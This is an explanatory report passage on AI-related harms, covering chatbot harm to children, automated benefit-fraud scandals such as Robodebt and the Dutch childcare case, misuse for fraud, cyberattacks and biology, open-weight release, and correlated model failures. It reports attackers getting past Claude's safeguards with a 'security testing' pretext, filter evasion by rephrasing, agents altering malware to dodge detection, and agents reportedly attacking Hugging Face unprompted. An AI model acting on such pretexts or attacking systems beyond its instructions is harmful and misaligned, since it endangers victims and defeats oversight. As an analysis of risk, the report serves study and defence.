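A single lawsuit also can't show how common such harm is. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They judged the main failure in 146 (11%) to be overreliance or a design that made the system seem misleadingly human. One of these was the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had spent months in a relationship with a chatbot character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities.

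Across the whole collection, the researchers classified the harm to the child as self-harm in 69 incidents and as compulsive use in 79. These figures cover other kinds of AI besides chatbots, such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok, and the collection includes cases with only a credible risk of harm. The researchers also consider their findings about types of failure provisional because the people classifying the incidents often disagreed.

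The true number of children who depend on chatbots in a harmful way could be much higher than these counts, since dependence that develops in private rarely leads to a reported incident. The counts also can't give a rate, because they leave out children who used the same products without harm.

Jiao and colleagues also warn that companies' tests can miss this danger when they judge each reply separately. Each message can look acceptable even if months of them draw a child away from other people. The researchers recommend checking whole conversations, letting parents see some of what is happening, and requiring chatbots to bring in help when a child shows signs of self-harm.

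## Organisations that automate wrong decisions

An agency or company that builds a wrong decision into its procedures can repeat the mistake for hundreds of thousands of people. Usually, the institution adopts a flawed rule or model, applies it to a whole population, leaves the people it flags to prove their innocence, and is slow to correct the mistake.

### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

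A hypothetical agency runs a fraud detector over one million benefit claims, 1% of them fraudulent. The detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

About 85% of the flagged claims are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of honest claims flagged by mistake far outnumber the 90% of fraudulent claims that the detector catches. Statisticians call the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 1%, the base rate. Even if the detector caught every fraud, 83% of the flagged claims would still be honest. To bring that share down to half while still catching 90% of frauds, the agency would have to cut the rate of false flags from 5% to about 0.9%. It could also use the detector only where fraud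 is more common. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, only a third of the flagged ones would be honest.

A flag doesn't have to hurt anyone if an official investigates before the agency acts. But investigating 58,500 cases at an hour each would keep more than 30 officials busy for a year. To save money, an agency may instead write to everyone flagged and demand proof. If 40% of the innocent people reply and clear themselves, the other 29,700 are left with debts they don't owe.

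In a similar case in 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used flight records to look for families who might have left the country. Matching records like this does not require AI. At first HMRC stopped the families' child benefit without telling them beforehand. By January 2026 it had changed its approach and reinstated payments in over 70% of the initial cases, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*.

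### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the rule itself was wrong. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for a longer period, which the software divided evenly across the fortnights. If a woman was unemployed and on benefits for the first half of a year and earned A$26,000 in the second half, the software could assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would then seem to have had an income while on benefits, and so to owe money, even if she had reported everything correctly.

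A royal commission investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, officials compared benefit records with tax records and selected about 20,000 files a year, those most likely to involve an overpayment, for a person to check. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, without the human check or the selection that had kept the base rate of overpayments high.

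People who received a notice had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In trials, only about 40% of people had made contact. The software raised debts against those who didn't, including some who had moved and never received the letter. The department could also add a 10% penalty. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

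Department lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. By January 2017, news reports described many people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The government defended the scheme. The department at first withheld the 2014 advice from the ombudsman and then explained it away, and the ombudsman endorsed the scheme's rules. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected the cases they had ruled on but kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to settle a court case.

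The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Other counts of people harmed are higher because not everyone harmed had paid. *Accountability and justice* estimates that about 433,000 people had illegitimate debts, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The royal commission found that the scheme pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025). Reuters puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, whereas the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

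Some victims are still waiting for compensation. A court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028, almost 12 years after the scheme's full launch, as the expected start of individually assessed payments.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a machine-learning model to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff gave it thousands of correct and incorrect claims, from which it learned what tended to accompany errors. Every month it gave each waiting claim a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. The officials saw neither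 the score nor the reason a claim was selected, so automation bias in individual officials cannot explain much of what followed.

A harsh rule caused much of the harm. According to a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), an official could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand it back if some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. A family that received €10,000 and owed the nursery €200 could face a demand for all €10,000. Even a model that correctly identified small errors would direct officials to families whom such a rule could ruin.

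The model selected about 79,000 people for review between 2014 and 2019. They were more likely than other recipients to be single, to have a low income and to lack Dutch nationality. Until 2018, lacking Dutch nationality raised a childcare claim's score, which the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the office's handling of nationality data. In 2022 the ministry admitted that fraud teams had received the scores, after telling parliament that they had not.

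By the end of 2025, the redress programme had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and had identified 122,715 children who might qualify for support, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About a third of the parents gained recognition only at a second, fuller assessment, after the first found no proof that the office had wronged them. Compensation had passed €1.7 billion, according to the government's answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

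These figures cover the whole scandal, and the model's share of it is unknown. Amnesty International's *Xenofobe machines* (2021) describes how the office began paying childcare benefit in 2005 and enforced the rules strictly. Many parents became victims through fraud investigations into whole groups of families.

### MiDAS and Horizon

Michigan used software both to accuse people of benefit fraud and to find them guilty. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It used fixed rules to find differences between what claimants and employers had reported. According to a lawsuit by claimants, it also spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as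 fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone between 2013 and 2015, and found that 85% of them, about 34,000, were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, seven years after it stopped the fully automated findings.

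Horizon was ordinary accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Its bugs could make a branch seem short of money. The Post Office then demanded the missing sum from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters had little access to such evidence.

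The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that senior staff knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* quotes him as saying that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands responsible for losses that never existed. The convictions ran from 1999 to 2015, according to The Independent, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry's first volume appeared in July 2025. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes serious illness, alcohol addiction and bankruptcy among the victims. Williams could not rule out a real possibility that Horizon was connected to 13 suicides.

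### What carries over to AI

| System | Technology | Period of the errors | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed averaging rule | 2015–2019 | Mostly software |
| Dutch benefits model | Machine learning | 2013–2019 | Officials, after the model selected the claim |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | 2013–2015 | Software alone in most fraud findings |
| Horizon | Accounting software with bugs | 1999–2015 | Prosecutors and courts, relying on its figures |

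Three of the four scandals did not involve AI, and in the fourth, AI was used only to select whom to check. They are still relevant because most of the damage came from how the institutions acted after the error, and institutions could act the same way with a more advanced system. Hoffmann likewise concludes from recorded AI incidents that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities.

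AI does make the fault harder to find. Anyone who understood averaging could use a few payslips to show that a debt raised by Robodebt was wrong, but a learned model may contain no rule that a claimant could check. When Dutch members of parliament asked for the risk model, the ministry replied that it could not easily turn the model into readable documents, and instead sent more than 70 documents about it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. To check a learned model, the experts would also need data to test it on. The commission's other proposals, such as a clear path to review and a body that audits automated decisions, apply to AI without changes.

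A learned model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a model that American health care providers used to decide who should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been looking out for bias, but a test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

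AI also lets institutions automate more kinds of decisions. Robodebt could only compare numbers, whereas a language model can read a doctor's letter and conclude that a patient is fit for work.

### Arrests after a face search

The base-rate problem also affects police who search for a face in a large collection of photographs. If the collection holds ten million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, a search produces about ten innocent matches. At most one other match is the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the collection, every match is innocent.

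In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Brooklyn man, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. Software had listed him as one of several possible matches for a blurry security camera image, and the woman then picked him out of a set of photographs. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and his phone records placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

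A witness who picks the same man as the software is weaker confirmation of the match than detectives may think. The software finds people who look like the culprit, so a witness is unusually likely to mistake an innocent person it selects for the culprit too. A much better check would be evidence that doesn't depend on the man's face, such as an alibi, phone records or the kind of bank records that cleared Angela Lipps.

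The dozen or so wrongful arrests known in the United States cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because police forces seldom publish how many searches they run, and a defendant may never learn that a search led to the arrest.

### Refused care

The most prominent dispute over AI and refused care concerns UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its nH Predict software estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege in a lawsuit that the company stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, against doctors' advice. They say patients had to use up their savings or go without care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

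A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the insurer's refusal rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is consistent with the allegation but does not prove that the software caused the increase.

The families also allege that patients win over 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients, or two in every 1,000, appeal a refusal. The people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the share of all refusals that are mistakes could be lower than 90%. But a company that loses nearly every appeal can still save money if so few people appeal, which weakens its incentive to correct the mistakes.

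In January 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began a six-state trial in which companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. A clinician has to review each refusal, but this will protect patients only if the clinician has enough time and is free to disagree.

### Targeting in war

An error in military targeting can kill someone who has no chance to appeal. Hoffmann classifies AI targeting systems as "harm by design" because they cause harm even when they work. She notes that armed forces have reportedly used such systems in the conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel.

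The Israeli military has confirmed some details of the systems it uses in Gaza. In November 2023 it announced that a system called the Gospel was helping it produce targets quickly. It also acknowledges a system that reports call Lavender, which it describes as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups.

The more serious claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers cited by the magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that Lavender used machine learning to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about 10% of Lavender's selections were wrong. They also said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and says that analysts examine each target independently.

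If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the checks on all 37,000 took about 200 hours. But the figures don't show how many of those people the army attacked, or how many civilians died because of a wrong identification. The officers also described rules that allowed the army to kill many civilians in a strike on one correctly identified militant. Those deaths would result from a human decision, even if software had chosen the target.

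### Do human officials do any better?

Officials sometimes make large-scale mistakes without automation too. In 2015, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions issued guidance that did not let staff average the earnings of carers whose income varied, although the law allowed it. The error affected 26,000 carers, according to Beyond The Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026), a copy of a parliamentary report. Australia made the opposite mistake, averaging incomes when it should not have. Dunton (2026), in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, reports that members of parliament think the department still gives too little attention to its staff's errors.

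Michigan offers a rare comparison of error rates with and without human involvement. When the state agency reviewed its fraud findings, it concluded that 85% of those MiDAS had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. Human involvement probably helped, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even the lower error rate is too high to support leaving such decisions to officials.

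Scale matters more than the error rate. If officials check 20,000 honest claims a year and wrongly reject 10% of them, they harm 2,000 people. The detector in the example at the start of this section has half that error rate but wrongly flags 49,500 people, because it examines every claim.

Appeals are harder to compare. A person refused by one official may get a different answer from another, while software will repeat its answer until somebody changes it. Australians could appeal against a Robodebt, but the notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so few people could tell what to contest. But an agency can reverse a uniform error in one step. When Australia abandoned the scheme, it could refund every debt that rested on averaging without waiting for 381,000 appeals. In the Netherlands, officials had made the decisions one by one, and it took about 1,900 staff until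 the end of 2025 to assess nearly all the parents who had applied for redress.

An agency can combine the two by letting software choose the claims and having officials investigate them before anyone loses money. In the example, if officials checked every flagged claim and wrongly rejected 10% of the honest ones, 4,950 innocent people would end up with debts, compared with 29,700 if the agency only sent letters.

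## Deliberate misuse

When someone uses an AI system to rob or attack people, the mistake lies with whoever made that easy. A developer may underestimate what criminals can do with a model, a seller may misjudge who is using an account, and a government may leave hospitals with defences that were adequate against less capable attackers.

Giving AI systems the right aims does not solve the problem of deliberate misuse and may make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at virtually all mental work. The paper argues that if such a system reliably does what its users want, it will also help a user who wants to seize power. According to the paper, many current methods of making models follow people's wishes plausibly increase this danger, although developers could in principle find methods that don't.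 The conflict between following users' wishes and preventing misuse already arises on a small scale when an ordinary chatbot refuses to help a fraudster.

### What the risk depends on

The risk from any kind of misuse depends on five things:

- Willing actors: how many people want to cause this kind of harm, and how often they try.
- Access: how many of them can get a capable model and evade its safeguards.
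- Added help: how much more likely they are to succeed with the model than with a search engine and ordinary software.
- Remaining obstacles: what they still need, such as materials, practical skill or a way to collect the money.
- Defence: how many attempts other people stop or make harmless.

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a certain attack once a year. Without AI, 2% of them overcome the practical obstacles, and defenders stop 90% of those, so two attacks succeed. If an AI model raises the 2% to 3% for the half of attackers who can get it, the expected number of successes rises to 2.5. If defenders also use AI and stop 95%, it falls to 1.25, lower than before the model existed. But if the model makes the attack so easy to attempt that 5,000 people try it, and defenders still stop only 90%, the number rises to 12.5.

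A developer that tests only how much its model helps an attacker could therefore get an accurate result and still misjudge the risk.

### Fraud and impersonation

Many people are willing to commit fraud, and they don't need an advanced AI model to do it. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. About 22,000 of the complaints mentioned AI.

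| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
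| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because many of these scams may have used no AI. Scams reported as involving AI might also have succeeded without it. So the $893 million figure may greatly understate losses from fraud that used AI, and overstate the losses that AI added. Bengio and colleagues also found limited systematic data on how common and severe such harm is.

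People whose complaints mention AI report losing about $40,000 on average, almost twice the overall average. Most of that difference is because many of these complaints involve investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. Within investment fraud, the average loss is $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall.

AI probably helps fraudsters most by increasing the number of people they can approach. Suppose a scammer can hold 20 conversations at once and 1% of targets pay. That yields an average of one victim for every five rounds of conversations. A chatbot that is half as persuasive but holds 1,000 conversations at once would yield five victims per round. Labour has limited this business until now, and much cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams.

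A fraudster still has to collect the money, and defences at that stage can work whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a family that gets a desperate phone call in what sounds like a relative's voice can call him back. The FBI estimates that one of its operations against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

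### Cyberattacks

In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that attackers were using its models to develop new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025). But an attacker can also benefit from a model that does familiar work much faster.

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described such a case. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it was testing defences for a security company. Claude sometimes invented login details, which Anthropic considered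 an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. By September 2026, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some people attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required a team of skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026, and concluded that the ability to organise the AI's work, rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones.

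These disclosures suggest that a shortage of skilled people, one of the main obstacles to attacks, is disappearing. They don't show how common attacks are, because they cover only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected among its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages, so each company may know about only part of an operation.

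Police figures record the harm but seldom whether the criminals used AI. In 2025 the FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Only 16 of the complaints mentioned AI. A hospital locked out of its patient records has little chance of finding out whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the evidence from the 2025 campaign, and software companies can use models to search their own code for weaknesses. But finding a weakness doesn't protect users until the fix reaches them, and publishing the fix can reveal the weakness to attackers. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that a freely downloadable model could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each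 (listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). AI may therefore improve security for a cloud company that updates its machines within hours but worsen it for a small hospital that takes months.

### Biological weapons

Far fewer people want to release a dangerous virus than want to commit fraud, and the practical obstacles are much greater, but a single success could do far more harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help. Failing to rule out such help is only weak evidence that the models provide it, and most of the earlier evidence came from written questions, not laboratory work.

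Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

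Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to exclude chance. The largest gap was in learning to keep cells alive and growing, which 69% of the AI group did, compared with 55% of the others. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

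The people with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and those with AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that required detailed analysis of genetic sequences, and a novice may not recognise these errors.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is still informative, because experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

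The trial's result is harder to apply to later models, because its participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for the most advanced AI. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that its current models are more capable. A newer model may make fewer of the errors that held the novices back, and a trained biologist would recognise more of them. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which the researchers supplied, and combine the tasks into one project, which no participant had to do.

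The trial also measured only the added help AI gives, not whether AI leads more people to try. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year tried to make such a weapon and each had a one in 10,000 chance of success. The expected rate would be one success every 1,000 years. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, the rate would be about one every 700 years. If AI also persuaded ten times as many people to try, it would be about one every 70 years. A modest result in the laboratory therefore can't settle how large the risk is. Nobody has run a comparable test of how AI affects the number of people who try.

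### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its own service.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need capable AI under their own control. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the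 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The best argument against releasing a dangerous model openly is that nobody can take it back. Anthropic could watch the attackers who used Claude, ban them and improve its safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no company can monitor what they do next. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't complete the hacking test. Training GLM-5.2 to refuse more would not be enough. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, points out that people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

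SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This seems right for hospitals, though less so for large technology companies.

Attackers can also misuse closed models. They used one in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, and The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two others. Closed models still have the advantage that their developers can respond to misuse.

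How much the choice matters depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same things. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI and CAISI have also estimated the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 sets of tests, separates public tests from private ones.

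| Source | What the tests covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months |
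| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months |

CAISI estimated the lag from the release dates of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. The longer lag on private tests suggests that open models do less well on questions their developers could not have seen, so estimates from public tests may be too short. When closed models are improving quickly, even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, which had 32 steps and no active defenders, GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through.

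Open models can be much cheaper, however. A long run of that simulation cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that didn't get as far. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with a Claude model or 840 with DeepSeek's. Extra attempts help only with steps that the model can sometimes complete.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Six months may be enough for a software company to find and fix its worst weaknesses, but many hospitals would need longer to replace old equipment. The lag hardly matters for fraud, because older open models can already write a convincing message. The case for keeping a model closed is strongest if the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because a mistaken release could not be undone and six months is little time to build defences against a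 new disease. AISI says its results apply only to hacking, so the lag in biology could be different.

### Why past rates can mislead

An attacker searches for a system's weak point and keeps using it, whereas a self-driving car doesn't seek out the one kind of road on which its software fails. Suppose there are 100 ways to phrase a harmful request and a filter blocks 99 of them. Someone who picks one at random gets through 1% of the time. A persistent attacker tries them until one works, then uses it every time and perhaps sells it to others. When the developer closes the gap, the success rate drops to zero until someone finds another. An average over these periods would rarely match the actual rate at any given time.

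Attackers already adapt this way, and AI speeds them up. Anthropic found that one espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its software, and to change the software until the products no longer did. Other users spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose.

A safeguard can also move harm elsewhere. If one bank delays suspicious transfers, fraudsters may turn to customers of another bank. The first bank's losses fall, so it may overestimate how much the delay would reduce fraud if every bank adopted it.

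Fraud comes closest to having a stable rate, because so many criminals attempt it so often that no single discovery changes the total much, but the losses reported to the FBI still rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The record is a much weaker guide to rare attacks. Ten years without a certain kind of attack may mean that it is too difficult, or that nobody with the necessary skill has wanted to try. A new model could make the attack feasible within a day of its release, and a war could give skilled people a reason to attempt it.

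## Failures that spread through shared systems

A fault in a shared AI system can reach thousands of people even without an attacker. Suppose 400 hospitals use the same system to order drugs, and its supplier sends out an update that makes it misread kidney tests. Within an hour, all 400 are ordering wrong doses.

An error can also spread because automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. The hospitals' purchasing software treats the unusual orders as a sign of a shortage and buys all the stock it can find. Other hospitals' software reacts to the falling stocks in the same way, and the region runs out of the drug before a pharmacist has looked into it.

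Competition can make the damage worse. Hospitals, for example, may match their rivals' cuts to the spare staff who could do the work by hand. If every hospital makes these cuts, none can take another's patients when the shared system fails.

### Ten copies are not ten checks

In a common-cause failure, several parts or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose a model that checks drug orders approves 1% of the dangerous ones. If ten such checkers made mistakes independently, the chance that all ten would approve a given dangerous order would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If the ten were copies of one model, the chance could still be 1%, because they may all make the same mistakes.

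Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Running it several times can catch occasional slips, but not mistakes caused by gaps in what it has learned. If one copy wrongly approves one dangerous order in 100, and only a tenth of those mistakes come from such a gap, ten copies will still approve about one dangerous order in 1,000, and using a hundred copies won't lower that rate.

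Checkers with nothing in common can also fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older formula to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. The share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both is

average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance,

where the covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from task to task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the writer makes a flaw 1% of the time and the checker misses 1% of flaws. On hard tasks, both figures are 19%. Each rate averages 10%, so a manager who multiplied the averages would expect flaws to get through in 1% of tasks. The true figure is 1.8%, almost all of it from hard tasks.

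Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. He expects shared training to strengthen this effect, because a model that tends to write a certain flaw may also classify it as normal. Nobody has measured this effect directly for AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software.

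### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

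The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together.

The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N opinions with an average correlation of r are worth about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. The five models in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had a correlation of about 0.52, so together they were worth about 1.6 independent opinions. At that correlation, ten models would be worth about 1.8, and adding more would never bring the total to two.

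A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the others often outvoted it.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that models may agree on wrong answers because the questions are hard, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what one assumes about difficulty. A hospital that relies on one model to catch another's errors will miss the errors they share, whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because using a differently trained model won't help much with questions that are hard for every model.

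Choosing models for their differences seems to help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models that produced text in different ways from one another. These groups' majority votes gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups. Ghanem sees more promise in other kinds of checks, such as fixed rules or mathematical proofs. A rule that blocks any dose above a limit, for example, does not share a model's training.

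Similar models can also shut someone out of work. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some were presumably weak candidates any employer would reject, but a good applicant whose CV the models misjudge has few other places to apply.

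### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

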